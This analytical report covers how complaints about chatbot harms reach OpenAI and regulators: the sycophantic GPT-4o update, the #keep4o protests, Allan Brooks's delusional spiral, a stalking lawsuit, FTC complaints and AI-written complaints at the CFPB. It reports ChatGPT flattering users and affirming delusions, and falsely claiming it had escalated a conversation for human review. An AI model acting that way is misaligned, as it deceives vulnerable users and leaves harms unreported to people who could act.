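OpenAI began releasing the HH update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI spent two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier version first, according to Altman's posts on X, as reported by Fortune.

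The complaints worked about as quickly here as in the fastest of the Claude cases. Flattery was easy to demonstrate, since anyone could enter an absurd idea and post a screenshot of the reply. Public posts also let people compare answers and notice a pattern, whereas users rate one answer at a time. But the people mocking ChatGPT had recognized the flattery, and someone who believed it was presumably in more danger and less likely to post a complaint.

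The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding, so hundreds of millions of people continued to use GG.

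The reporters describe ChatGPT acting as an echo chamber for some people throughout that spring and summer. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot establish how common such crises were, or that ChatGPT caused them. OpenAI later sampled conversations to try to estimate how many users showed signs of crisis, a method that does not depend on complaints.

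Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025) that a company that tells a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious". Users would then stop sharing screenshots of obvious flattery, but those who believed the subtler flattery would still see nothing to report.

### OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative warnings

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its fuller postmortem, the company committed to treating problems of personality, reliability and deception as possible grounds for stopping a launch, and to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its reviews.

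OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Commercial pressure soon worked against these changes. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In early December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in a memo quoted in the Journal report that Low reposted. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

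Training on ratings does not in itself break the promise, which was about the kinds of warning that can stop a launch. The Journal also reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2. But those employees wanted more time to improve it, and the Journal did not mention any warning about its behaviour. None of these accounts describes a launch that OpenAI stopped because of testers' misgivings. Such a decision might never become public, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its promise.

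### Protests over the removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold and protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman admitted that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

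The protests continued for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, so the number of posts greatly overstates the number of people. The count also leaves out everyone who was upset but did not post on X. The wider public does not seem to have left ChatGPT. According to Barchart, Altman said that it reached new highs in daily users during the August backlash.

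Some of the anger was about safety measures. In late September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Wu classed about 8% of the readable posts as mainly about such interventions, including safety mechanisms and other restrictions on the model's behaviour. Questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestream in late October. Altman answered that the model was harming some users but that paying adults would keep it, at least for now.

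About three months after that assurance, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had become warmer and offered more personality options. The figure probably understates demand, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it in a sub-menu for every new chat. The Greek news site To Vima, which carried a Wall Street Journal report on the decision, noted that 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

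According to the Journal, OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they were scrapping the model partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm. OpenAI had left this reason out of its notice. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

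Posting on X peaked around the retirement, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions, but OpenAI went ahead with it this time. It let business customers keep GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers can still build on the model until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

### The protesters' case

Many protesters had practical grounds for objecting. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or similar tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable. In Wu's larger collection, 28% of the posts that gave a reason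 argued that no other model was an adequate replacement. Wu's percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the posts.

Losing the choice seems to have made people angrier. Lai found demands about users' rights in 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice, but in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". Only 31 posts fell into the second group, so Lai treats the difference as suggestive. OpenAI might have received fewer complaints in August if it had given notice and let people switch in their own time.

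Users' distress at losing GPT-4o was also real. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him repair his relationship with his parents. He cried when he learned of its retirement. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who had a companion persona on GPT-4o, feared that removing the model could lead to suicides. Nobody can check what would have happened to Estrella without GPT-4o, but many accounts of harm from the model have the same weakness, so it would be unfair to believe only one kind of account.

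The day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, the blogger Willison noted that someone already relying on the model for life advice could suffer from losing it suddenly, even if more cautious answers were better in general. A complaint from such a person reports real harm caused by OpenAI's decision. But it is evidence about the removal, and it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4o was safe to keep.

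Strong attachment to a model may be part of the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its withdrawal. On that view, a more harmful model could produce a larger protest when it is removed. The size of a protest can't confirm this, though, because people also protest when they lose something that was simply good. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that in November 2026 users mourned the model's coming retirement and called its replacement inferior.

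### When complaints rise and danger falls

Complaints rose in April 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic, and again in August, when it made ChatGPT less sycophantic. The evidence that GPT-5 was safer came from tests of its answers, not from users' opinions. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice suited to them. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The tests did not measure how many people came to harm or the distress of users who lost GPT-4o.

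In April, the users who complained wanted OpenAI to withdraw a model that flattered people, and those who complained in August wanted it to bring one back. OpenAI did as they asked both times, and the August decision gave paying users six more months with a model that Altman acknowledged was harming some of them. A rule that escalates complaints by volume would probably have been triggered in both months. The volume tracked how dissatisfied users were, and dissatisfaction can move in the opposite direction to harm. An unpopular change may still be unsafe, and the users protesting it may be right, so someone has to read the complaints before acting on their number.

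## A warning to the ChatGPT helpdesk: the case of Allan Brooks

In May 2025 ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, that he had made a mathematical discovery that the world's safety depended on. When he realised none of it was true, he wrote to OpenAI's helpdesk. He described the harm and offered to share the full conversation, and the company's first personal reply explained how to change his settings.

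### Nineteen days in May 2025

Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began on 6 May, after he had watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how ChatGPT praised his amateur ideas as a new kind of mathematics, then told him this mathematics could break the encryption that banks and governments rely on. On 15 May, following ChatGPT's directions, Brooks sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He was soon spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and barely eating.

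Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He often asked ChatGPT whether he was delusional, and it told him he was not. The version of GPT-4o he was using was still sycophantic, even after the April rollback.

On 24 May, Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped Brooks see that his discovery was not real. He had consulted it before, but he had asked leading questions and its answers had accepted his premise. This time he described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini put the odds that it was real at close to 0%. He spent half an hour pasting answers back and forth between Gemini and ChatGPT, until he had no doubt that the discovery was false.

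By then Brooks had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. The New York Times analysed the transcript, which ran to over 3,000 pages, for an account published in August 2025. DT Next reprinted the account as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

### ChatGPT's false promise to report itself

Brooks first tried to complain through ChatGPT itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript and quotes it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). When Brooks said that OpenAI needed to know immediately, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT claimed that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told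 him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

ChatGPT had no way to request a human review. A language model can convincingly confirm that it has done something without having the tool to do it. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the claims of a review so persuasive that he asked the company whether ChatGPT could now request one. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT could not.

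A user who believes such a promise has no reason to contact anyone else, so OpenAI's helpdesk receives nothing, even though the user has recognised the harm, blamed the system and tried to report it. Brooks was sceptical enough to write to the company as well, but nobody has published an estimate of how many users relied on the promise alone. Adler mentions another distressed man, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025. OpenAI could probably estimate the number of lost complaints by searching ChatGPT's past answers for such promises.

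OpenAI's automated helpdesk has also given users false information about how to report a problem. When Tiernan Ray of ZDNET (2025) tried to report a bug in October 2025, the support chatbot and automated emails both directed him to a reporting function inside ChatGPT. A human spokesperson told him that no such function existed.

### The helpdesk's replies to Brooks

According to Adler, Brooks wrote to the helpdesk that ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build science-fiction weapons and urged him to contact government agencies. He reported a "severe psychological impact" and feared that others might not get out in time.

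After an automated screening message, OpenAI told Brooks how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. Brooks answered that his complaint was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for immediate escalation to the company's Trust & Safety or legal team. In the next reply, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT can "hallucinate", or make things up, and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

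A support worker did acknowledge the problem, writing in a reply quoted by Milton that the case went "beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and showed a "critical failure in the safeguards". Milton does not say whether this reply came before or after the two generic ones, but its wording suggests that it came after. Someone at the helpdesk therefore understood the complaint, but Adler told Nolan that support had not escalated the case to Trust & Safety. None of these accounts describes a later investigation.

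ChatGPT's false promise and the helpdesk's generic replies need different fixes. OpenAI could train ChatGPT to tell users that it cannot file reports and to link to a working form. That would not have helped Brooks once his complaint reached the helpdesk, where someone needed to recognise how serious it was and pass it on. According to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*, Adler recommends staffing support teams with people trained to handle traumatic experiences like Brooks's.

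OpenAI replied to Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. It listed referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and reminders to take breaks, but no changes to the helpdesk.

Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that the company had rushed GPT-4o to market and designed it to be addictive and deceptive. OpenAI called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" in a statement to Milton. It had not filed a defence by March 2026.

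### What a check of the transcript could have found

Adler tested whether software could have spotted the problem. He used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built to study users' emotional well-being and released publicly in March 2025. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

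These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline from ordinary conversations, since a student who gets every sum right will also receive a lot of agreement. Adler also applied the tools to a conversation he already knew had gone wrong. The test shows that OpenAI had tools that could have flagged the spiral, which is weaker than Milton's conclusion that the company had everything it needed to prevent it. Zeff notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running any such classifiers on conversations at the time.

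A helpdesk could check more specifically for the pattern of a delusional spiral. According to researchers interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI’s delusional spirals and what to do about them*, the user offers a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the model affirms it and keeps reassuring the user without pushing back. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tried a similar approach to detecting users' one-sided attachment to chatbots. A general-purpose model scored each turn several times, judging it in light of the whole preceding conversation. The researchers present the work as a small feasibility study.

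Checking only conversations that people complain about would also produce far fewer false alarms than checking every conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 90% of delusional conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Conversations checked | Delusional ones | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 ordinary conversations | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
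| 1,000 attached to complaints of psychological harm | 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |

The same classifier is almost useless as an alarm in the first row but reliable in the second, because delusions are much more common in reported conversations.

Brooks's complaint was clear enough that a member of staff could have read a few pages instead of using a classifier. Software would have been more useful for checking whether the same thing was happening to other people. Adler suggests that companies use AI to search conversations for concepts instead of exact words. OpenAI could have used Brooks's case as a template to find other conversations in which ChatGPT told someone that they had made a historic discovery and must alert the authorities. Such a search could find people who still believed what ChatGPT was telling them, though it would intrude on their privacy.

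### Where a new kind of harm gets lost

At a large helpdesk, software usually sorts a message before anyone reads it closely. It matches the customer's words or chosen category to a known type of problem, then sends a standard answer. If the customer objects, the message may go to a support worker, who can pass it to a specialist team. This works well for forgotten passwords, because the problem is common and the answer is known.

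OpenAI's helpdesk receives millions of requests a year, and OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* explains that a virtual assistant handles each new chat first. A human joins if the assistant cannot resolve the issue. However, the assistant may treat a complaint like Brooks's as resolved because it has found an answer to a different question. The reason his complaint drew advice on personalisation is not public, but his story involved both ChatGPT's persona and its memory of him, and either could have matched an existing category.

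Sorting complaints into the wrong categories also hides patterns. *Empowering teams to unlock insights faster at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes classifiers that sort the company's support tickets into product areas and themes, and a research assistant that summarises them for product teams. The successes it lists include finding a faulty set-up process and complaints about slow image generation. Such a system could file complaints arising from delusions under several headings. One user might complain about ChatGPT's personality, another about a wrong answer and a third about the cost of a subscription. Brooks had upgraded his because ChatGPT told him it needed more computing power. If complaints were split this way, no category would grow enough to set off a volume trigger.

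OpenAI has a way to add categories. Support staff can propose new classifiers when they notice new patterns, according to *Improving support with every interaction at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2025). The company published that description four months after Brooks complained, so it may not match the system he encountered. The process also relies on staff noticing a pattern across similar cases, which is difficult if the virtual assistant answers most of them. A severity trigger for any report of psychological harm, whatever its category, would have needed only one report.

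Some customers still could not tell in 2026 whether a person had read their messages. A developer trying to activate a promotional offer received four rounds of replies signed "Mayumi, OpenAI Support" and concluded that an AI had written them (Albumentations' *OpenAI support is an AI* (2026)). *OpenAI's Human Review Does Not Pass the Turing Test*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, makes a similar accusation about the handling of a report of two technical faults. Each account is one customer's impression, and neither complaint was about safety.

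### Warnings from relatives and former partners

Brooks's brother, colleagues and children noticed that something was wrong while he still trusted ChatGPT. Other people are often better able to complain about a delusion than the person who has it. After Brooks posted his story online, he helped build a support community with the Human Line, an organisation Étienne Brisson founded after a relative came to believe he was in love with his AI. Milton reports that Brooks was overseeing a group of more than 200 people by January 2026, and that many of the women in it had joined to get help for a man in their life. The group gathered similar cases in one place, but it can't show how common such harm is because people join it as a result of being harmed.

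A person writing to OpenAI about someone else's account faces extra obstacles. The company accepts reports of problematic conversations that a user has shared, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A worried wife may never have seen the conversation or received a link to it. The company also has to consider malicious reports, since a stalker could use the same form to try to get a victim banned.

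In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a lawsuit filed by Edelson PC in April 2026, an anonymous San Francisco woman alleges that her former boyfriend stalked her, and that ChatGPT fed his delusions and helped him write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and business contacts. Some news coverage described three ignored warnings, but only the last came from her. The table follows her account, and no court has yet decided whether it is true.

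| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI received | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 28–29 August | An automated flag on the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" | Closed the account and rejected his appeal, then restored access the next day and apologised |
| About 31 August | Emails from the man, one linking to a report that named Doe | Told him to check that he had logged in to the right account |
| Soon afterwards | His plea for a phone call in "a matter of life or death", with a claim to be writing 215 scientific papers | Restored his paid subscription |
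| 13 November | Doe's report, with the man's name and email address and a request to ban him | Called the report "extremely serious and troubling" the next day, then sent her nothing more |

The man threatened Doe over the following weeks, according to the filing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial. These events support her warning that he was dangerous, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused his behaviour or that a ban would have stopped it.

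Doe has stronger evidence about the emails than about what OpenAI's staff knew. She wrote or received copies of the emails that the filing quotes, but she has no direct access to the man's conversations. Her lawyers allege that a human reviewer restored his account in August even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". They know the title from a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, and elsewhere in the filing they present it as a sign of what he did after OpenAI restored his access. The reviewer may therefore never have seen that conversation.

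OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit and had blocked the relevant accounts, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. It rejected Doe's other requests, including one to tell her if the man tried to use ChatGPT again. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). That is hard to reconcile with the reply to Doe in November, unless "the situation" meant the man's release, which a court ordered the same day. A judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, without ruling on whether the company was at fault.

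If Doe is right, OpenAI could have checked her report, because it held the conversations and had already flagged the account once. A support worker who could see that history would have had good reason to escalate her report. The filing does not establish whether the person who answered her, who signed only as "Jomar", could see it.

By August 2025, OpenAI had announced that a small team reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others and could refer cases to the police, according to Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. But that process started with what OpenAI detected in conversations, while Doe's warning arrived by email.

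OpenAI later began letting ChatGPT users choose a contact for the company to alert if the user appears to be at serious risk of self-harm (OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*). A trained person reviews every alert before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. The alerts go from OpenAI to the contact, so a relative who notices the danger first would presumably still have to write to the helpdesk.

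## Complaints to US and UK public bodies: few about ChatGPT, a flood elsewhere

In March 2025 a mother in Utah told the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication. Her complaint, which appears in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, said she had found no phone number for OpenAI. The FTC received only about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT in more than two and a half years, too few to show how common any harm is. Another US agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), received 6.6 million complaints about financial companies in 2025, and its count has grown so fast that people disagree about what it measures.

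### What people told the FTC about ChatGPT

Three news organisations used public-records requests to obtain complaints from the FTC. WIRED received 200 that mentioned ChatGPT. Most were about ordinary matters such as subscriptions, but at least seven of them alleged delusions or similar crises. Gizmodo asked only for the past year's complaints about ChatGPT. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers several AI companies.

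| Who asked | What the complaints were about | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | ChatGPT | January 2023 to August 2025 | 200 |
| Gizmodo | ChatGPT | About a year, to summer 2025 | 93 |
| FedScoop | Major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic | Includes complaints from 2025 | About 200 |

Adding these numbers would count some complaints twice, because the periods overlap. The two totals of 200 match only by coincidence, since FedScoop's includes complaints from people who disliked Claude's usage limits and from some who had confused Elon Musk's company xAI with a cryptocurrency service.

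FedScoop's collection also includes complaints from people upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. One described shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat. A single total for "psychological harm" would therefore include both complaints that a model was dangerous and complaints about a model's removal.

Gizmodo printed eight of its 93 complaints in full, all from February to July 2025. A Virginia resident in their sixties had stayed awake for more than 24 hours, believing that assassins were after them. A Washington resident reported that ChatGPT had assured them for almost an hour that they were not hallucinating, then suggested that those assurances might have been hallucinations. At least three of the complaints describe events before OpenAI's sycophantic update of late April, so the update cannot explain them.

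In another complaint, a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania said they had asked ChatGPT in early April to save some writing. ChatGPT claimed it had escalated the problem to human support and was contacting them every hour, then admitted it had contacted nobody. The FTC received this complaint the month before ChatGPT made a similar false claim to Allan Brooks. The FTC does not ask companies to answer individual complaints, so OpenAI may never have seen it.

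Some of the evidence in these complaints is weak. One person reported that ChatGPT had confessed to being programmed to deceive users, and another that it had confessed to putting the brand before customers' well-being. Language models can make up such confessions, so neither shows how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. The Washington complaint is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped to write it, though the experience it describes may still be real.

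### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) uses users' conversations rather than complaints to estimate how many people show signs of distress or attachment. It estimates that 0.07% of the people active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

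OpenAI gave only percentages. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which gives:

psychosis or mania: 0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

suicidal planning or intent: 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

City AM's *ChatGPT* also gives a figure of roughly 560,000. The true number could be quite different. OpenAI warned that it had to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases. If its method wrongly flagged only 2 in every 10,000 users, about 160,000 of the 560,000 would be errors.

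Calculating a reporting rate requires the number of people ChatGPT harmed, which OpenAI did not estimate. Dividing WIRED's seven grave complaints by 560,000 does not establish that 1 harmed user in 80,000 complains to the FTC, mainly because signs of psychosis in a conversation do not show that the chatbot caused it. People with psychosis use ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else, and some would have had the same symptoms without it.

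The answer depends heavily on this missing number. If ChatGPT caused or worsened the symptoms of 1 in 1,000 of those people, seven complaints would be 1 for every 80 of the 560 people harmed. If it harmed 1 in 10, or 56,000 people, they would be 1 for every 8,000. The periods and places also differ, since OpenAI's figure covers users worldwide in one week, while WIRED's complaints went to a US agency over 31 months. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of weeks would not help, because many of the same people probably appear every week.

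The 560,000 figure may also leave out some people whom ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania and classed isolated delusions as a less severe signal, so the figure might not include someone like Brooks, who believed in a false mathematical discovery.

OpenAI also measured how ChatGPT responded to these users, and estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. This is useful evidence about the chatbot's behaviour and, unlike a count of complaints, it does not depend on how willing users are to complain. But it does not show how many users came to harm before or after the update.

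### What seven grave accounts can establish

Seven complaints are enough to show that people are alleging a particular kind of harm and to justify an investigation. Several accounts from different states also make it less likely that the whole problem is one person's misunderstanding, unless the complainants had all read the same news story.

Investigators can also use the complaints to decide where to look. The Washington user gave the date, the length of the session and the number of exchanges, which might be enough for OpenAI to find the conversation. Reporters could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed the names, but the agency can presumably contact complainants who left their details and ask for transcripts.

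Without that work, the seven accounts do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's delusions. They also can't show how common such delusions are or whether they are becoming more frequent, since ChatGPT was gaining users and the press was covering chatbots and mental illness at the time.

Checking only whether a complaint is literally true could also screen out some of the most worrying ones. A North Carolina user accused OpenAI of stealing their "soulprint" after about 18 days of intensive work with a chatbot, and ended by writing that they were struggling and felt very alone. The accusation of theft is hard to take seriously, but a reviewer who closed it as an intellectual property complaint would miss that the user may well have been in the kind of crisis that the others describe.

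### What the FTC did next

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The complaints only partly matched this concern, since none of the people in Gizmodo's selection who gave their age was under 30. An FTC spokesperson did not tell FedScoop whether the agency was using complaints to investigate any particular AI service.

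By early October 2026 the FTC had confirmed an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. Curi (2026) first reported the demands for the news site Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Her source said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

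The complaints came before the investigation and may have contributed to it, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. Axios linked the investigation to a series of AI safety incidents, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes growing public concern about the most advanced models. Some complainants had written to the FTC about privacy, which its demands also cover, but an agency investigating an AI company would probably ask about privacy anyway. The FTC could settle the question by publishing how it chose its targets.

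### The surge at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Complaints to the CFPB, by contrast, have risen sharply. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports a fivefold increase by September 2026 and attributes it to ordinary people using AI to write complaints. The bureau's own *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows a larger increase that began earlier.

| Year | Complaints received | Compared with 2019 |
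|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 times |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 4.7 times |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 9.0 times |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 18.8 times |

Chen does not name a starting year. A fifth of the 2025 total is about 1.3 million, which falls between the totals for 2021 and 2023. "Fivefold" therefore probably describes growth from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 2025. Somebody may simply have repeated the figure in September 2026.

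Chatbots cannot have started the increase, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before AI writing tools were common. They could have accelerated it, since the total roughly doubled in 2024 and again in 2025, after those tools had become common.

Most of the growth came from complaints about credit reporting, meaning the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. These made up 5.8 million of the 2025 total, or 88%, and had increased more than 37-fold since 2019. Complaints about everything else increased about fourfold, from roughly 200,000 to 830,000. Something about credit reporting must explain the difference, because if the only cause were that AI had made it easier to write to the government, complaints about mortgages and bank accounts should have grown just as fast.

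### Rival explanations

The CFPB blames "bad actors" who use AI to flood it with duplicate and spurious complaints. In a later statement, it gave a longer list of causes, including credit repair companies (which charge people to improve their credit records), social media influencers who encourage followers to complain, AI tools that file on a person's behalf, and businesses that dispute accurate information. A person who disputes a debt they really failed to pay is making a false report, but their credit score may rise if the credit bureau deletes the record. Few people who complain about a chatbot would benefit in this way.

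Mullins, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, claims that 95% to 98% of complaints to credit reporting agencies come from credit repair organisations. The CFPB's data do not support an estimate of abuse that high. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud and 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved, together about 9% of the complaints that the bureau sent to companies. Mullins's figure may overstate abuse, because a credit repair firm can file with its customer's permission, and the 9% may understate it, because companies cannot spot every fraud.

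Another weakness of the fraud returns is that one national credit bureau made more than 90% of them. The three big bureaus hold records on many of the same people, so it would be surprising if nearly all the fraudsters had complained about just one. That bureau may have been better at detecting fraud or quicker to allege it. Either way, the number of returns depends heavily on how one company handles complaints.

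The Frank on Fraud blog post *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* describes using an AI model to examine more than 3.8 million published complaint narratives, and concludes that 43% came from templates. This is good evidence that many people did not write their complaints from scratch, but weaker evidence of fraud, because someone with a genuine error on their record may also use a template. The CFPB publishes a narrative only with the person's consent, so the sample may differ from the other 13 million complaints in the database.

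AI makes copied complaints harder to detect. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, explains that credit reporting agencies use software that rejects batches of complaints with the same phrases. A chatbot can reword each complaint, so an organised campaign can look like complaints from thousands of separate people. Rewording may also help honest people, whose complaints the software might otherwise reject for sharing wording with others.

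Consumer advocates at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) instead argue that complaints rose because credit records contain widespread errors and the usual dispute process works badly, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). The three big credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with relief other than money, such as a corrected record, up from 1.3 million in 2024. So many corrections would be hard to explain if nearly all the complaints were baseless. But a credit bureau might delete an accurate record because that costs less than defending it, and the CFPB found that companies used the "relief" category in different ways.

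The share of complaints that ended in relief seems to have fallen. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that more than half of the credit reporting complaints filed in 2024 resulted in relief. In 2025 companies closed 40% that way. The share would fall if a larger proportion of complaints were false, but also if companies no longer feared the regulator. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* cites anonymous bureau officials who said that companies had little incentive to take part because they faced no threat of enforcement. The same article suggests that news coverage of the bureau and worry about the economy had encouraged people to complain, which would be stimulated reporting.

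The bureau's explanation also calls for some caution because the bureau's leaders have wanted to shrink or close it, and there is less reason to keep the staff who handle complaints if most complaints are spurious. Businesses that receive complaints have a similar interest in calling them fraudulent, while advocates have an interest in calling them genuine. Credit repair companies and copied templates are clearly part of the increase, but many people probably have real errors on their records, and AI may have added to both kinds of complaint. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the proportions. A researcher could produce a much better estimate by contacting the people named in a random sample of complaints and checking the disputed records.

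### AI-written complaints in the UK and elsewhere

UK public bodies also report that AI is adding to their work. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes complaints growing in number and length, and public servants who blame chatbots for the resulting "AI clog". The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK consumers and financial firms, has reported a sharp increase in complaints drafted with AI, according to *When AI floods government services* by the Dutch research organisation TNO. Some of these complaints cite sources that do not exist. TNO mentions a court case in which a municipality and the court both spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on such sources.

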